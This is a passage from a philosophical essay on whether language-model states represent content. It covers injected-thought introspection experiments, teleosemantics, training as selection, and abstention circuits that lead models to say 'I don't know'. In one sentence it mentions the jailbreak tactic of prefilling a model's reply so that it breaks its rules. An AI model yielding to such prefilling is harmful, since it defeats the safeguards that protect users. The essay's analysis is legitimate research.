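Zou and colleagues reject Singh and colleagues' contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting, arguing that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection as long as the model doesn't translate the disturbance directly into an answer. They argue that direct translation is unlikely because resetting the gate heads suppresses most reports of a position, even when the router heads' outputs still come from an injected run.

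This is good evidence that the report depends on an intermediate step, but it leaves Ramsey's question open. A gun with a safety catch also has one part that determines whether it fires and another that determines where the bullet goes, and we understand how they interact without supposing that the catch represents anything. To show that the gate heads represent the model's state, we would need to know what else the model does with their output. Singh and colleagues propose that one mark of stronger evidence is the model's use of the signal for calibration, hedging or control. Neither circuit study tests for this, as both examine answers to a direct question about injections.

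### Detecting that something is there

Another of those marks is that a signal should generalise in a way that suits its supposed content. If the content were *my processing has been disturbed*, random directions should set the signal off too, since they are at least as foreign to the model as the concept of bread. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the strength that worked well for concepts. The models in the localisation task did no better with random directions than with no injection. Perhaps later layers hardly respond to most random directions, in which case little was disturbed. Otherwise the content must be narrower, such as *a concept is active here that the text doesn't explain*.

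The mechanism that detects an injected concept may not register which concept it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the mechanism had partial access to the concept, we would expect the wrong guesses to be related to it, but they weren't.

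Lederman and Mahowald also found that injecting the concept only while the model read the prompt, and not while it wrote its reply, barely changed detection but made the model much less likely to mention the concept. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply on average, while its right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. The model probably first detects that something is there, and then the continued injection gradually pushes it towards talking about the concept. That gradual push is like Lindsey's example of stimulating a model to say "love".

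The control questions cast doubt on some of the detections too. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report that another model had received an injection as to report one in itself. Even at one of the better settings, where this didn't happen, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent responses, and in 16% it reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so its reports probably reflect both a real signal and a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

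Detection can depend heavily on which concept researchers inject without identifying that concept. Similarly, a smoke alarm can be more sensitive to burning oil than to burning paper, yet make the same sound for both.

Whether the signal is a metarepresentation by Shea's test depends on its content. If the content is *this pattern of activity is atypical*, the signal isn't a metarepresentation, because it is about another state only as a physical object, like the remark about the printer. But if the content is *this state represents something unrelated to the conversation*, the signal concerns what the state represents, and so can be a metarepresentation even if it doesn't specify the concept. Both possibilities would lead to nearly the same reports, and none of these experiments distinguishes between them.

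### A detector with no history of detecting injections

Under consumer theories, what a signal represents depends on what its past use achieved, but here there was no such use. Ordinary training doesn't include injections, so no mechanism in these models owes its survival to reporting them. Lindsey acknowledges that the procedure puts models in a situation unlike any they face in training or deployment.

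Macar and colleagues found that the ability to detect injections arises as a by-product of other training. They examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of its training. After the stage in which it learned to imitate example replies, the model reported an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. After the researchers trained it on 5,000 ordinary pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as better, its rate of true detections exceeded its rate of false ones by 14 percentage points. Training only on pairs about mathematics, or only on pairs about computer code, also produced some of the ability. The advantage disappeared when the researchers randomly swapped which reply was marked as better.

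This history doesn't matter on an informational theory such as Usher's, on which present correlations determine content, because in the laboratory the signal occurs when researchers inject a thought. On Millikan's theory, the signal's content depends on its history. The signal could still represent injections even though they are new, just as a chameleon's new skin pattern can have a function. If training preserved a mechanism because it flagged any internal state that didn't fit the conversation, an injected thought would be a new instance of the condition that the mechanism represents, and the report would be correct in the Normal way. But it is hard to show that training preserved the mechanism for something so general.

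The gate features may have a more modest function. Macar and colleagues searched ordinary text for the passages that most strongly activate the main gate, and found phrases such as "can't say no" and "Oh no", and lists of questions where the next answer was "No". In such text, a signal that raises the probability of "no" helps the model when "no" is the next word or the right answer. On a consumer theory, the gate would then represent something like *a negative fits here*, which is about the text. An injection that suppresses the gate may lead the model to say truly that it detects something, but the model would be lucky in the same way as the thirsty monkey that finds a pool on its way to a dry stream.

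Preference training may have given the gate a further function. In the base model, which has only learned to predict text, injections suppress the gate much less. Macar and colleagues don't know what in the later training changed this. A clue is that the vectors for the concepts the model detects best tend to lie along a direction associated with words like "facts" and "knowledge" and opposed to words like "confused". Steering along this direction makes the model write more assertively, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the model normally uses it to recognise factual content. If training rewarded that use, the signal is about the subject under discussion, or perhaps about how confidently to discuss it.

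The best candidate for a self-directed function comes from another of Lindsey's experiments. Lindsey forced Claude to reply with an arbitrary word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually answered that it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the forced reply, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the reply had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to consult its earlier activations when it judges whether a word was intended.

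This ability is useful because people who want a model to break its rules sometimes write the start of its reply for it, and Anthropic trains Claude to resist this. A mechanism that compared the words in the reply with what the model had been about to say would help. Its signal would be correct only if the word that an earlier state represented as coming next differed from the word that appeared, which is close to the structure of a reward prediction error. On a first-order reading, however, the injection may only make bread seem relevant to the earlier sentence, so that the model judges whether the word suits the context. It is also uncertain whether this mechanism contributes to reports of injected thoughts, because Lindsey found that the two abilities responded best to injections at different layers.

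Researchers can also supply the missing history by training a model on injections. Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa did this with a version of Qwen2.5 32B, which then detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. On a consumer theory, its detector could well have the function of reporting injections. But a signal with the content *someone has added a vector* would still fail Shea's test, because it describes only a physical change to the activations. The content would have to include what the altered state represents. Macar and colleagues came closer to this by training a single vector to make Gemma 3 27B both report an injection and name the concept. With the vector permanently added, the rate at which the model did both rose by 55 percentage points on 100 concepts that they hadn't used in training. However, the vector seems mainly to have made the model more likely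 to report what it could already detect, so it is unclear whether the detecting circuit acquired a new function.

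## Whether training gives parts of a transformer functions

On a consumer theory, the athlete direction has content only if some history explains why later layers use it as they do. The examples so far depend on the assumption that training provides this history by preserving whatever raises the model's score. This assumption needs a defence because, unlike organisms, a transformer's weights do not reproduce.

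### How training strengthens a connection

Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent runs the model on some examples and measures its loss, a number that is higher when the outputs are worse. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps on a huge number of examples.

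Take the example of 1,000 questions about birthplaces again. Let the signal *s* be 1 when a player's name is rare and 0 otherwise, and let the weight *w* determine how strongly the signal leads to "I don't know". The probability that the model abstains is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−*ws*)).

At first *w* is 0, so the model abstains half the time whatever the name. Let *g* be the benefit of abstaining, which is +1 if the model's answer would have been wrong and −1 if it would have been right. Training that aims to raise the score changes *w* in proportion to the average of

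p(1 − p)*sg*.

Only the 510 rare players contribute to this average. Abstaining gains a point on 450 of them and loses one on 60, so the average is 0.25 × (450 − 60) / 1,000, or about 0.1, and the weight grows. If the model knew twice as many rare players, the weight would grow more slowly. If wrong answers had no penalty, the average would be −0.015 and the weight would fall below zero, so rare names would make the model less likely to abstain.

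The connection therefore grows because the signal correlated with wrong answers, which is the kind of explanation a consumer theory requires. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. A connection then lasts only if the gradient keeps restoring it, so its continued usefulness explains why it persists.

Training doesn't give every part of a model a function. Some weights keep part of their random starting values because they hardly affect the loss, and some abilities, like detecting injected thoughts, seem to be by-products.

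### Selection without a population

Natural selection works on a population of varying organisms, in which traits that help their bearers leave more offspring become more common, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* doubts that gradient descent is a form of selection, because it has no competing candidates to accept or reject.

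The doubt matters if functions require a population. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defends a theory on which a trait's function is an activity that caused it to persist or reproduce better than other traits in a population. The members of the population must affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. The theory is meant to cover more than evolution. According to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Garson thinks that it can explain the functions of brain connections that survive competition and of behaviours that animals learn through reward, and that Millikan's theory can't.

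Perhaps the connections inside one network are such a population, since they affect one another's chances of being strengthened. Once one connection makes the model abstain almost every time it should, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and the gradient does little to strengthen a second connection with the same effect. But weights aren't much like organisms or synapses. They grow, shrink and change sign, and it is unclear what would count as one of them surviving.

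Another reply is that gradient descent does what selection would have done. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a procedure that makes random changes to a network's weights and accepts or rejects them according to their effect on the loss. They proved that when the changes are very small, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, which disappears when averaged over many runs. If this procedure can give a connection a function, it would be odd if gradient descent couldn't, since both strengthen the connection because of its effect on the loss. But the equivalence concerns how the weights change, so a philosopher who thinks that functions require actual rivals can accept the proof and still deny that gradient descent confers functions.

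On Millikan's theory, parts of a transformer could have functions however this dispute is resolved. A mechanism whose function is to make things that suit their circumstances can give derived functions to what it makes, such as a chameleon's new skin pattern. Engineers designed the training algorithm to produce networks with low loss, so the parts it produces could have derived functions too. Those functions would then depend on the engineers' purposes. According to Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory, whose account of word embeddings appears below, treats the role of designers' intentions as an open debate. Engineers wanted a model that declines when it should, but they probably had no intentions about any particular direction.

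Shea's theory requires less, because learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome in one individual, without a population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this idea to gradient descent. This seems right, since content depends on whether a mechanism's effects explain its presence, and the calculation for *w* shows how they can.

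### Text or the world

We still need to know which effects training rewards. In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns only to predict the next token of existing text. This raises the worry that the model may be unable to represent the things the text is about, which Williams calls text-boundedness. Williams illustrates it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and uses the patterns in the signals to learn to send plausible replies. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it seems unable to represent one, however well it uses the word.

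Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a consumer-based theory to a simple case, the Word2Vec algorithm of 2013. Word2Vec gives each word a vector, called an embedding, by training a small network to predict which words occur near which others. The part of the network that uses the vector for "coconut" succeeds if the vector corresponds to the words that "coconut" tends to occur near. Mallory concludes that embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear, so the vector for "coconut" is about the word.

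Word2Vec has no attention heads and no later tuning, but *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion about large language models. It argues that the features of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), because the models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history for representing anything more.

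Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more optimistic. They agree that predicting tokens is the model's proximate function, but argue that it can serve an ultimate function that concerns the world. Because there are many more descriptions than situations, a model of limited size may predict text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board.

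Othello has strict rules, and the board determines which moves are legal. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is messier and claim only that pretraining can have this effect in limited domains. Basketball players' birthplaces aren't obviously such a domain. If a player is famous in a country whose newspapers are missing from the training text, a direction that tracks obscurity and one that tracks rarity in the text should give different values for that player. Pretraining would have preserved the direction that tracks rarity, because that helps predict the text.

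Coelho Mollo and Millière put more weight on preference tuning. People rank a model's replies by standards that include truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its replies get higher predicted rankings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this rewards internal states for carrying information about the world, because whether a reply is true depends on how the world is.

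Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, questions whether functions that arise from training on text could involve the world in this way. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that preference tuning connects a model to the world only through the human raters. A model that gives a false birthplace is penalised only if someone notices the error, whereas a frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry whether or not anyone notices. Similarly, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs. If the raters wrongly think that a player was born in Chicago, tuning rewards the answer "Chicago".

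This is the earlier problem of the scoring program with a mistake in its list. It matters less for self-monitoring than for representing players, because *the answer would be false* and *the raters would reject the answer* are both about the model's answer. The octopus argument is even less of a problem for *nothing has been retrieved*. A language model may never come into contact with a coconut or an athlete, but its later layers are in direct causal contact with its earlier ones. A direction could therefore have the function of tracking a failed retrieval even if the model represented nothing outside text.

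### Whose ignorance?

The words "I don't know" raise a separate difficulty, because in human-written text they normally report the writer's ignorance. If a forum user is about to admit not knowing where Michael Jordan was born, a next-word predictor does best by predicting the admission, even though it could supply "Brooklyn". Pretraining therefore ties these words to evidence about the writer, such as a hesitant style. A mechanism that pretraining preserved because it predicted such admissions would represent another person's ignorance.

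Pretraining can still reward a signal about the model's own recall, but through the probabilities the model gives to answers. Suppose that, in sentences stating where little-known players were born, the model always retrieves a city and is right 12% of the time. The loss on a word is −log₂ *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave it. If the model always gives the retrieved city a probability of 0.9, its loss averages about 2.9 bits. If it always gives that city 0.12, its loss averages about 0.5 bits. Both figures leave out the loss from choosing among the other cities, which is the same in both cases.

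A mechanism that lowered the model's confidence in unreliable retrievals would therefore help with prediction, and pretraining might preserve it for that reason. On Millikan's theory, it could represent that the retrieved city is probably not the next word. This is close to *the answer being formed is probably false*, but its correctness depends on what people have written. If most writers give the wrong city, the wrong city counts as correct. The mechanism also might respond only to how rare the name is, as the abstention mechanism did.

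### Two ways to teach a model to decline

After pretraining, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" on its own behalf. In instruction tuning, they train it to reproduce replies that people have written or chosen in advance. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, was first tuned on replies that contractors had written. Coelho Mollo and Millière think instruction tuning alone might give a model functions that involve the world. Suppose an instruction-tuning dataset pairs questions about obscure players with "I don't know" and questions about famous ones with a city. Those replies would be the same whichever model trained on them.

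Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built a dataset whose replies depend on what a particular model knows. They tested the model on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with known answers. Because a model may answer the same question correctly on one try and not on another, they measured its confidence and set a threshold for counting it as knowing the answer. For questions below the threshold, they replaced the answer with a standard refusal.

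The two methods favour different signals. Suppose the fixed set uses "I don't know" for all 510 rare players in the running example, and the model-specific set uses it for the 490 players whose birthplaces the model doesn't know. When a model learns by imitation, the weight on a signal *s* changes in proportion to the average of *s*(*y* − p), where *y* is 1 if the set's reply is "I don't know" and 0 if it is a city. If the model again starts by abstaining half the time, the first changes are as follows.

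| Signal available to the model | Fixed set | Model-specific set |
|---|---|---|
| Active for the 510 rare players | 0.255 | 0.195 |
| Active for the 490 players the model doesn't know | 0.205 | 0.245 |

The gradient strengthens the rarity signal more with the fixed set, and the signal of the model's own ignorance more with the model-specific set. This difference comes entirely from the 100 players for whom rarity and ignorance don't match. If the model has both signals, the one that matches the replies perfectly should gradually displace the other as training continues.

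The model may have only the rarity signal. Training on the model-specific set would still strengthen that signal, because rarity predicts ignorance well, and the resulting mechanism could look just like one produced by the fixed set. On a consumer theory, though, their contents would differ. With the fixed set, "I don't know" was the right reply because the player was obscure, whatever the model knew, so the direction would represent obscurity. With the model-specific set, the reply was right because this model had failed the test, and obscurity was only a clue to that. The direction would then represent something about the model, even though it had no access to what the model had retrieved.

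A second model might have learned the birthplaces of all the obscure players. If researchers train it on the fixed set, it learns to decline questions that it can answer. Under the method of Cheng and colleagues, they would test the model first and leave those refusals out of its training set.

Even model-specific data doesn't select for exactly *the answer would be false*. Cheng and colleagues normally set the threshold at 1.0, so a single wrong answer means the question is paired with a refusal. If a model is asked a question ten times and has a 90% chance of being right each time, it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. The question will therefore probably be paired with a refusal even though the model's next answer would probably be true. The content looks more like *this model doesn't answer this reliably*. The replies in the data also reflect what the model could recall before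 tuning, which tuning may change. Reinforcement learning that scores the model's current answers avoids this problem.

The content of a model's state may also be some mixture of rarity, topic and the state of the model's own retrieval that has no name in English. Coelho Mollo and Millière raised this possibility in a 2026 blog post about their paper, writing that the contents of models' states may be partly or wholly alien because models have unfamiliar histories and standards of success. If so, none of the candidate contents would be exactly right, though we could still ask whether the content concerned the player or the model.

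### An old signal with a new use

Tuning rarely has to create a new signal. Ferrando and colleagues found that directions that exist before chat tuning also affect refusals after it. Biology has many similar cases. For example, feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth or display, and some later acquired the function of helping birds fly.

A direction might likewise arise in pretraining because it helped the model to predict text about unfamiliar names, and tuning might then give it control over abstention. This resembles the learning that Dretske described, in which reward gives an existing state control over behaviour. On a producer-based theory like Neander's, the direction would probably still represent an unfamiliar name, since tuning has changed only its effects. On Millikan's theory, the new consumer can give the direction a new content. On Shea's theory, if both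 uses continue, the content has to help explain success in both, which favours a content about the name.

Tuning has to explain why the direction is connected to "I don't know", and the direction's survival alone doesn't show that it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states which help a model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because they carry information that matters for success. But fine-tuning is usually short compared with pretraining and may leave most weights nearly unchanged, so useless states persist too. Researchers could test this by tuning one copy of the model on its own failures and another on refusals assigned to questions at random. If the direction survives equally well in both copies, it survives mostly because tuning changes the weights so little. If only the first copy develops a strong connection from the direction to "I don't know", researchers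 have better reason to say that tuning gave the direction a new function.

The new function might concern the model's weights rather than its current activations. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of its activations. The model-specific method tests what a model can recall, which depends on its weights. If tuning on data from this method preserves a direction, that direction might therefore represent that the weights don't hold a player's birthplace. Only representing that a city now active in the residual stream is false would require a present state with false content.

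### The duplicate with no history

If content depends on history, two systems can be physically identical but differ in content. In Donald Davidson's thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a living person. On most teleosemantic theories, Swampman's brain states have no functions and so represent nothing, although he talks and acts just like the original.

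Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. Developers train one model normally, while a second, untrained model happens to get the same weights when a computer sets them at random. They conclude that the untrained model's states represent nothing about the world, because no history determines which of its outputs are successes. They add that even brief further training would begin to supply such a history.

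In a variation, a model goes through only pretraining and by luck ends up with the weights of a fully tuned model. Any functions it has come from predicting text. Its athlete direction would make it decline the same questions as the tuned model, but no one ever rewarded it for declining. A history of preventing wrong answers by declining therefore couldn't be what makes the direction represent a wrong answer.

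On a historical theory, a model whose random weights happened to match a trained model's would lack the functions that training gave the other. Many people will find this hard to accept, because every experiment on the activations would give the same result for both models. Recording and steering can show what a direction responds to and what effects it has, but on a historical theory, finding out what it represents also requires knowing how developers trained the model, which companies often don't disclose. These consequences may be tolerable. Evolutionary biologists also need evidence about the past to establish what a trait is for, and random weights have a negligible chance of matching a trained model's. A downloaded copy is different, because its weights result from the original's training.

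Landau and Keren instead take Swampman to show that a theory that accepted only evolutionary history would struggle to explain how language models represent anything, since the models didn't evolve. They consider Shea's inclusion of learning a useful response. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, notes that one could trace a model's purposes through the training algorithm to the people who designed it, and from them to evolution, but says the theory doesn't need to include this. Neither suggestion gives functions to the parts of the untrained duplicate, because its weights were neither learned nor designed.

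### Doing without past selection

Some philosophers have therefore looked for alternatives that don't depend on the past, as *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2024) explains. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner) proposes that a representation's content is whatever the representation tends to carry better information about over time, as the system learns from prediction errors. Suppose a bird has a state that responds to flies and also to other small, dark, moving specks. Reward alone doesn't determine whether the state represents flies or specks, because both correlate with food to some degree. But if the bird can notice its mistakes and learns to ignore specks that aren't flies, the state comes to track flies better, so on Buckner's theory it represents flies.

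For the athlete direction, this suggests studying how it changes during training. Researchers could save versions of the model at several stages and measure the direction's activity on the 60 rare players whom the model knows and the 40 common ones whom it doesn't. If activity falls for the 60 and rises for the 40, training is making the direction track the model's own ignorance more closely. With the fixed set of refusals, we would expect activity to rise for the 60 and fall for the 40. The measurement would also be informative on a historical theory, because it shows which exceptions the training corrects.

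There are three obstacles to applying the theory itself. First, Buckner bases content on an agent's *own* ability to detect that it has represented something incorrectly, whereas in training an outside algorithm does the comparing. Second, developers often keep a model's weights fixed after release, so it may do no further learning except within a conversation. Third, Buckner assigns contents at the level of whole agents, which suits a question about what the bird takes the speck to be better than a question about one direction among thousands.

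Shea's theory aims to explain how systems succeed at tasks. Rupert (2021), in *Content without Function*, wants to remove success from the theory altogether. He argues that cognitive science mostly explains patterns in behaviour, whether or not they count as successes. For example, after seeing the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it, people are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Psychologists explain this effect with representations, but it is neither a success nor a failure. The same goes for delusions, and for people's refusal to eat what they know is fudge because it is shaped like faeces. Similarly, meteorologists can explain hurricanes without treating them as failures of the weather.

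Rupert has a point about language models, since researchers use representations to explain a model's false answers and odd habits as well as its achievements. If representations only had to explain patterns of behaviour, the untrained duplicate would also be easier to deal with, because it shows the same patterns as the original. But we needed success to distinguish between the candidate contents. A rarity detector makes the model decline questions about all 510 rare players, including the 60 whose birthplaces it can give correctly, and obscurity explains that pattern perfectly. *An answer would be wrong* became a serious candidate because it explained why declining was worth learning. Without that explanation, we would have no reason to say that the direction represented the model's errors unless it tracked them more closely than it tracked the player's obscurity.

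## What abstention circuits respond to and use

To apply these theories to a real model, we need to know what makes an abstention signal strong and what later layers do with it. Researchers have studied both since 2024, mostly by comparing questions a model answers with questions it declines. The signals they have found differ between models and don't all seem to do the same job.

### What the unknown-name direction follows

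Ferrando and colleagues found their directions in the base version of Gemma 2, at the last token of each name, and the best ones were in the middle layers. The unknown-name direction is active for "Michael Joordan", for a film called "20 Angry Men" and for a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The producer seems to respond when the words don't combine into a name the model has learned. It isn't just detecting unusual words, because the words in the film and song titles are ordinary.

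The unknown-name directions were also active more often for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. A new song can be a worldwide hit and still be missing from the training text, so this is evidence against the content *the subject is obscure* and for a content about what the model has learned. The evidence is weak because most new songs are also obscure.

Brzezinka (2026) makes a better attempt to separate fame from the model's knowledge in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*. Brzezinka trained probes to distinguish well-known Polish names from invented ones, using activations at the end of the question, and measured fame by visits to each subject's Polish Wikipedia page. For two of the models, Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, the familiarity score helped predict wrong answers even after Brzezinka took page visits and the type of subject into account. So the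 score probably carries some information about the model's own knowledge, though page visits are only a rough measure of fame.

On the consumer side, Ferrando and colleagues found three effects of the unknown-name direction, one of which is a change in refusals. Besides steering with the direction, they edited every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along it, and the model then declined much less often. Che and Li found that ordinary values of the direction barely affect abstention. The two results are hard to reconcile, but deleting a direction from every layer and token is a much larger change than varying its value within the usual range.

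Steering also affects the attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads normally attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering along the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to a famous name, and steering along the known-name direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew a certain player, film, city or song. Steering along the unknown-name direction made "yes" less likely relative to "no", and steering along the known-name direction made it slightly more likely.

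If these are all genuine uses, the direction's content has to suit each of them, as Papineau's defence of Millikan requires. When the model has stored nothing about a name, attending less to it is harmless, and "no" is the right reply when asked whether it knows the name. *The model has no stored facts about this name* would therefore explain all three uses. *The subject is obscure* would not, because a model that has learned an obscure player's birthplace should attend to the name and answer. The content about stored facts resembles *nothing has been retrieved*, but it concerns the model's memory rather than the current run. The direction would then be about the model without being a metarepresentation. However, these effects came mostly from strong steering, and some may be by-products that training never rewarded.

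Ferrando and colleagues also found a different direction in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, at the point just before the reply begins. They excluded questions the model declined and compared its right answers with its wrong ones. Given one of each, the direction's activity identifies the wrong answer about 73% of the time. A signal at this point fits *the answer being formed is probably false* better than a signal at the name does. But in ordinary text, the direction is also active on statements about what other people don't know, such as that a fire's cause "remains under investigation". Nor does the direction's ability to predict errors show that later layers use it to prevent them.

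### Declining by default

Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders to trace a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the model with questions about which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When they presented this as a sentence to complete, outside a conversation, the model wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

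The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active for almost any user message feed into these, so the pathway to declining is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. When the name is Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and the unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers.

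The researchers tested this by changing the features' activity. When they activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features during the question about Jordan sometimes made it reply with a word like "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

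If the can't-answer features are active by default for every user's question, their initial activity carries no information about any particular player. The signal that suppresses them does, so we should ask what that signal represents. In the example of 1,000 questions, a known-name signal would be active for the 490 common players. A model that declined unless this signal was active would give 450 right answers and 40 wrong ones, for a score of 410, the same score as when a rare-name signal triggered abstention. On Millikan's theory, though, the known-name signal would represent that *an answer given now would be right*, because letting the answer through gains a point only if that is true.

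The 510 abstentions would then need no signal about ignorance. A door that stays locked until someone enters the code doesn't have to detect that a stranger doesn't know the code. A model could reliably say "I don't know" because nothing had switched off its default, without any state representing that it didn't know. We can easily overlook this possibility if we start from the words of the reply and look for something inside the model that corresponds to them.

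The unfamiliar-name features complicate the real case, because the final strength of the can't-answer features depends on the default, how unfamiliar the name is and whether known-answer features are active. On Shea's theory, as with other multi-stage computations, perhaps only the combined signal would represent that an answer would be wrong.

### Familiar names with missing facts

This mechanism failed in the Karpathy example, where the known-answer features were weakly active although the model lacked the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, those features were inactive and the model said it couldn't confidently name one. Once a familiar name has suppressed abstention, other parts of the network still have to produce an answer. The paper the model attributed to Karpathy was a reasonable guess because it is well known in his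 field.

On a consumer theory, training connected the known-answer features to the suppression of abstention because the answers that followed were usually right. The features therefore represent that an answer would be right. An answer about the paper by Karpathy would not have been right, so the features misrepresented the situation. The producer responded to a well-known name as it usually does, but the name was a poor guide here, so nothing in the model had to break. The same thing happens in the example of 1,000 questions with the 40 common players whose birthplaces the model never learned.

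On a producer-based theory like Neander's, the signal was correct because Karpathy's name is familiar, and the error was in the later layers, which treated familiarity as sufficient for answering. As with the athlete direction, any further uses of these features could support the view that they represent something about the name.

These misfires should be more common for some questions than for others. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the gap between how well a model knows a thing's name and how well it knows when the thing was founded is wider for more prominent things. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but only a few give the year it opened. Models gave wrong answers to as many as 37–47% of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1% of questions about capitals. A signal that depends only on the name would be equally strong for both kinds of question.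 Researchers could therefore ask a model several questions about the same famous person and check whether the known-answer features are weaker for facts it doesn't know. The features might have been weakly active in the Karpathy case for this reason, or just because Karpathy is less famous than Michael Jordan.

The opposite mistake also occurs. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an earlier study by Brzezinka, found that Gemma-4-12B consistently declined to identify 28 of 42 obscure athletes, 24 of 42 invented ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. It declined real but obscure athletes at least as often as invented ones, so it wasn't detecting that a person didn't exist. Brzezinka's later study found that the seven well-known athletes mostly had names that looked less familiar in the model's activations. Steering along a familiarity direction could raise the refusal rate for well-known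 subjects from 24% to 100%, or lower it for unknown ones from 73% to zero. Familiarity seems to affect this model's decision in both directions, although steering alone doesn't show how large the effect is at familiarity's natural strength.

### Questions that have no answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* why models often answer even when their activations contain signs that they shouldn't. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. One collection includes questions to which nobody has a definite answer. Another pairs some questions with passages that don't contain the answer, and the third removes a document the model would need for its reasoning.

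Just before the reply begins, a model assigns a score to every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention:

Δ = (best score for answering) − (best score for abstaining).

If Δ is positive, the model is about to answer. Δ was higher for a random answerable question than for a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

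Each attention head and multi-layer perceptron adds its output to the residual stream, so its contribution to Δ can be calculated separately. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to make Δ larger for answerable questions and smaller for unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open or close all the gates and kept the components whose gates did not follow it. These made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the model than those that promote abstaining. The researchers describe the later components as corrective signals that are often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

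The effects of removing components suggest that the later, abstention-promoting ones act like a general level of caution that tips borderline cases, while the answer-promoting ones contain most of the information about which questions have answers. Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped more decisions from abstaining to answering than the reverse, but Δ still separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well as before. Removing the answer-promoting components damaged this separation much more. A corrective signal sounds like a metarepresentation because it seems to respond to a mistake already under way, but these results fit *withhold the answer* better than a description of a particular answer as false.

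The way the researchers chose the components supports this reading. They counted a component as abstention-promoting if training kept its gate closed, and training tends to close a gate when that helps separate the two kinds of question. The procedure therefore didn't select components for pushing harder towards abstention when a question had no answer.

The choice of questions also limits what the experiment can show about self-monitoring. Whether a passage contains an answer is a fact about the passage, so a signal that tracks it is a first-order representation. Nguyen and colleagues don't consider wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the problem in the athlete case. Their circuit could be the same one that makes a model decline questions about obscure players, but we can't tell from the questions they used.

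One of their results does separate informational theories from consumer theories. They trained a small network to read the chosen components' contributions one by one, before the model adds them together. In 81.4% of cases, the network correctly decided whether to answer, 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own Δ, and it reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7%. The components evidently carry information that the model doesn't use. That information could still determine what the components represent on an informational theory, but on a consumer theory it can't contribute to their content if only the researchers' network reads it.

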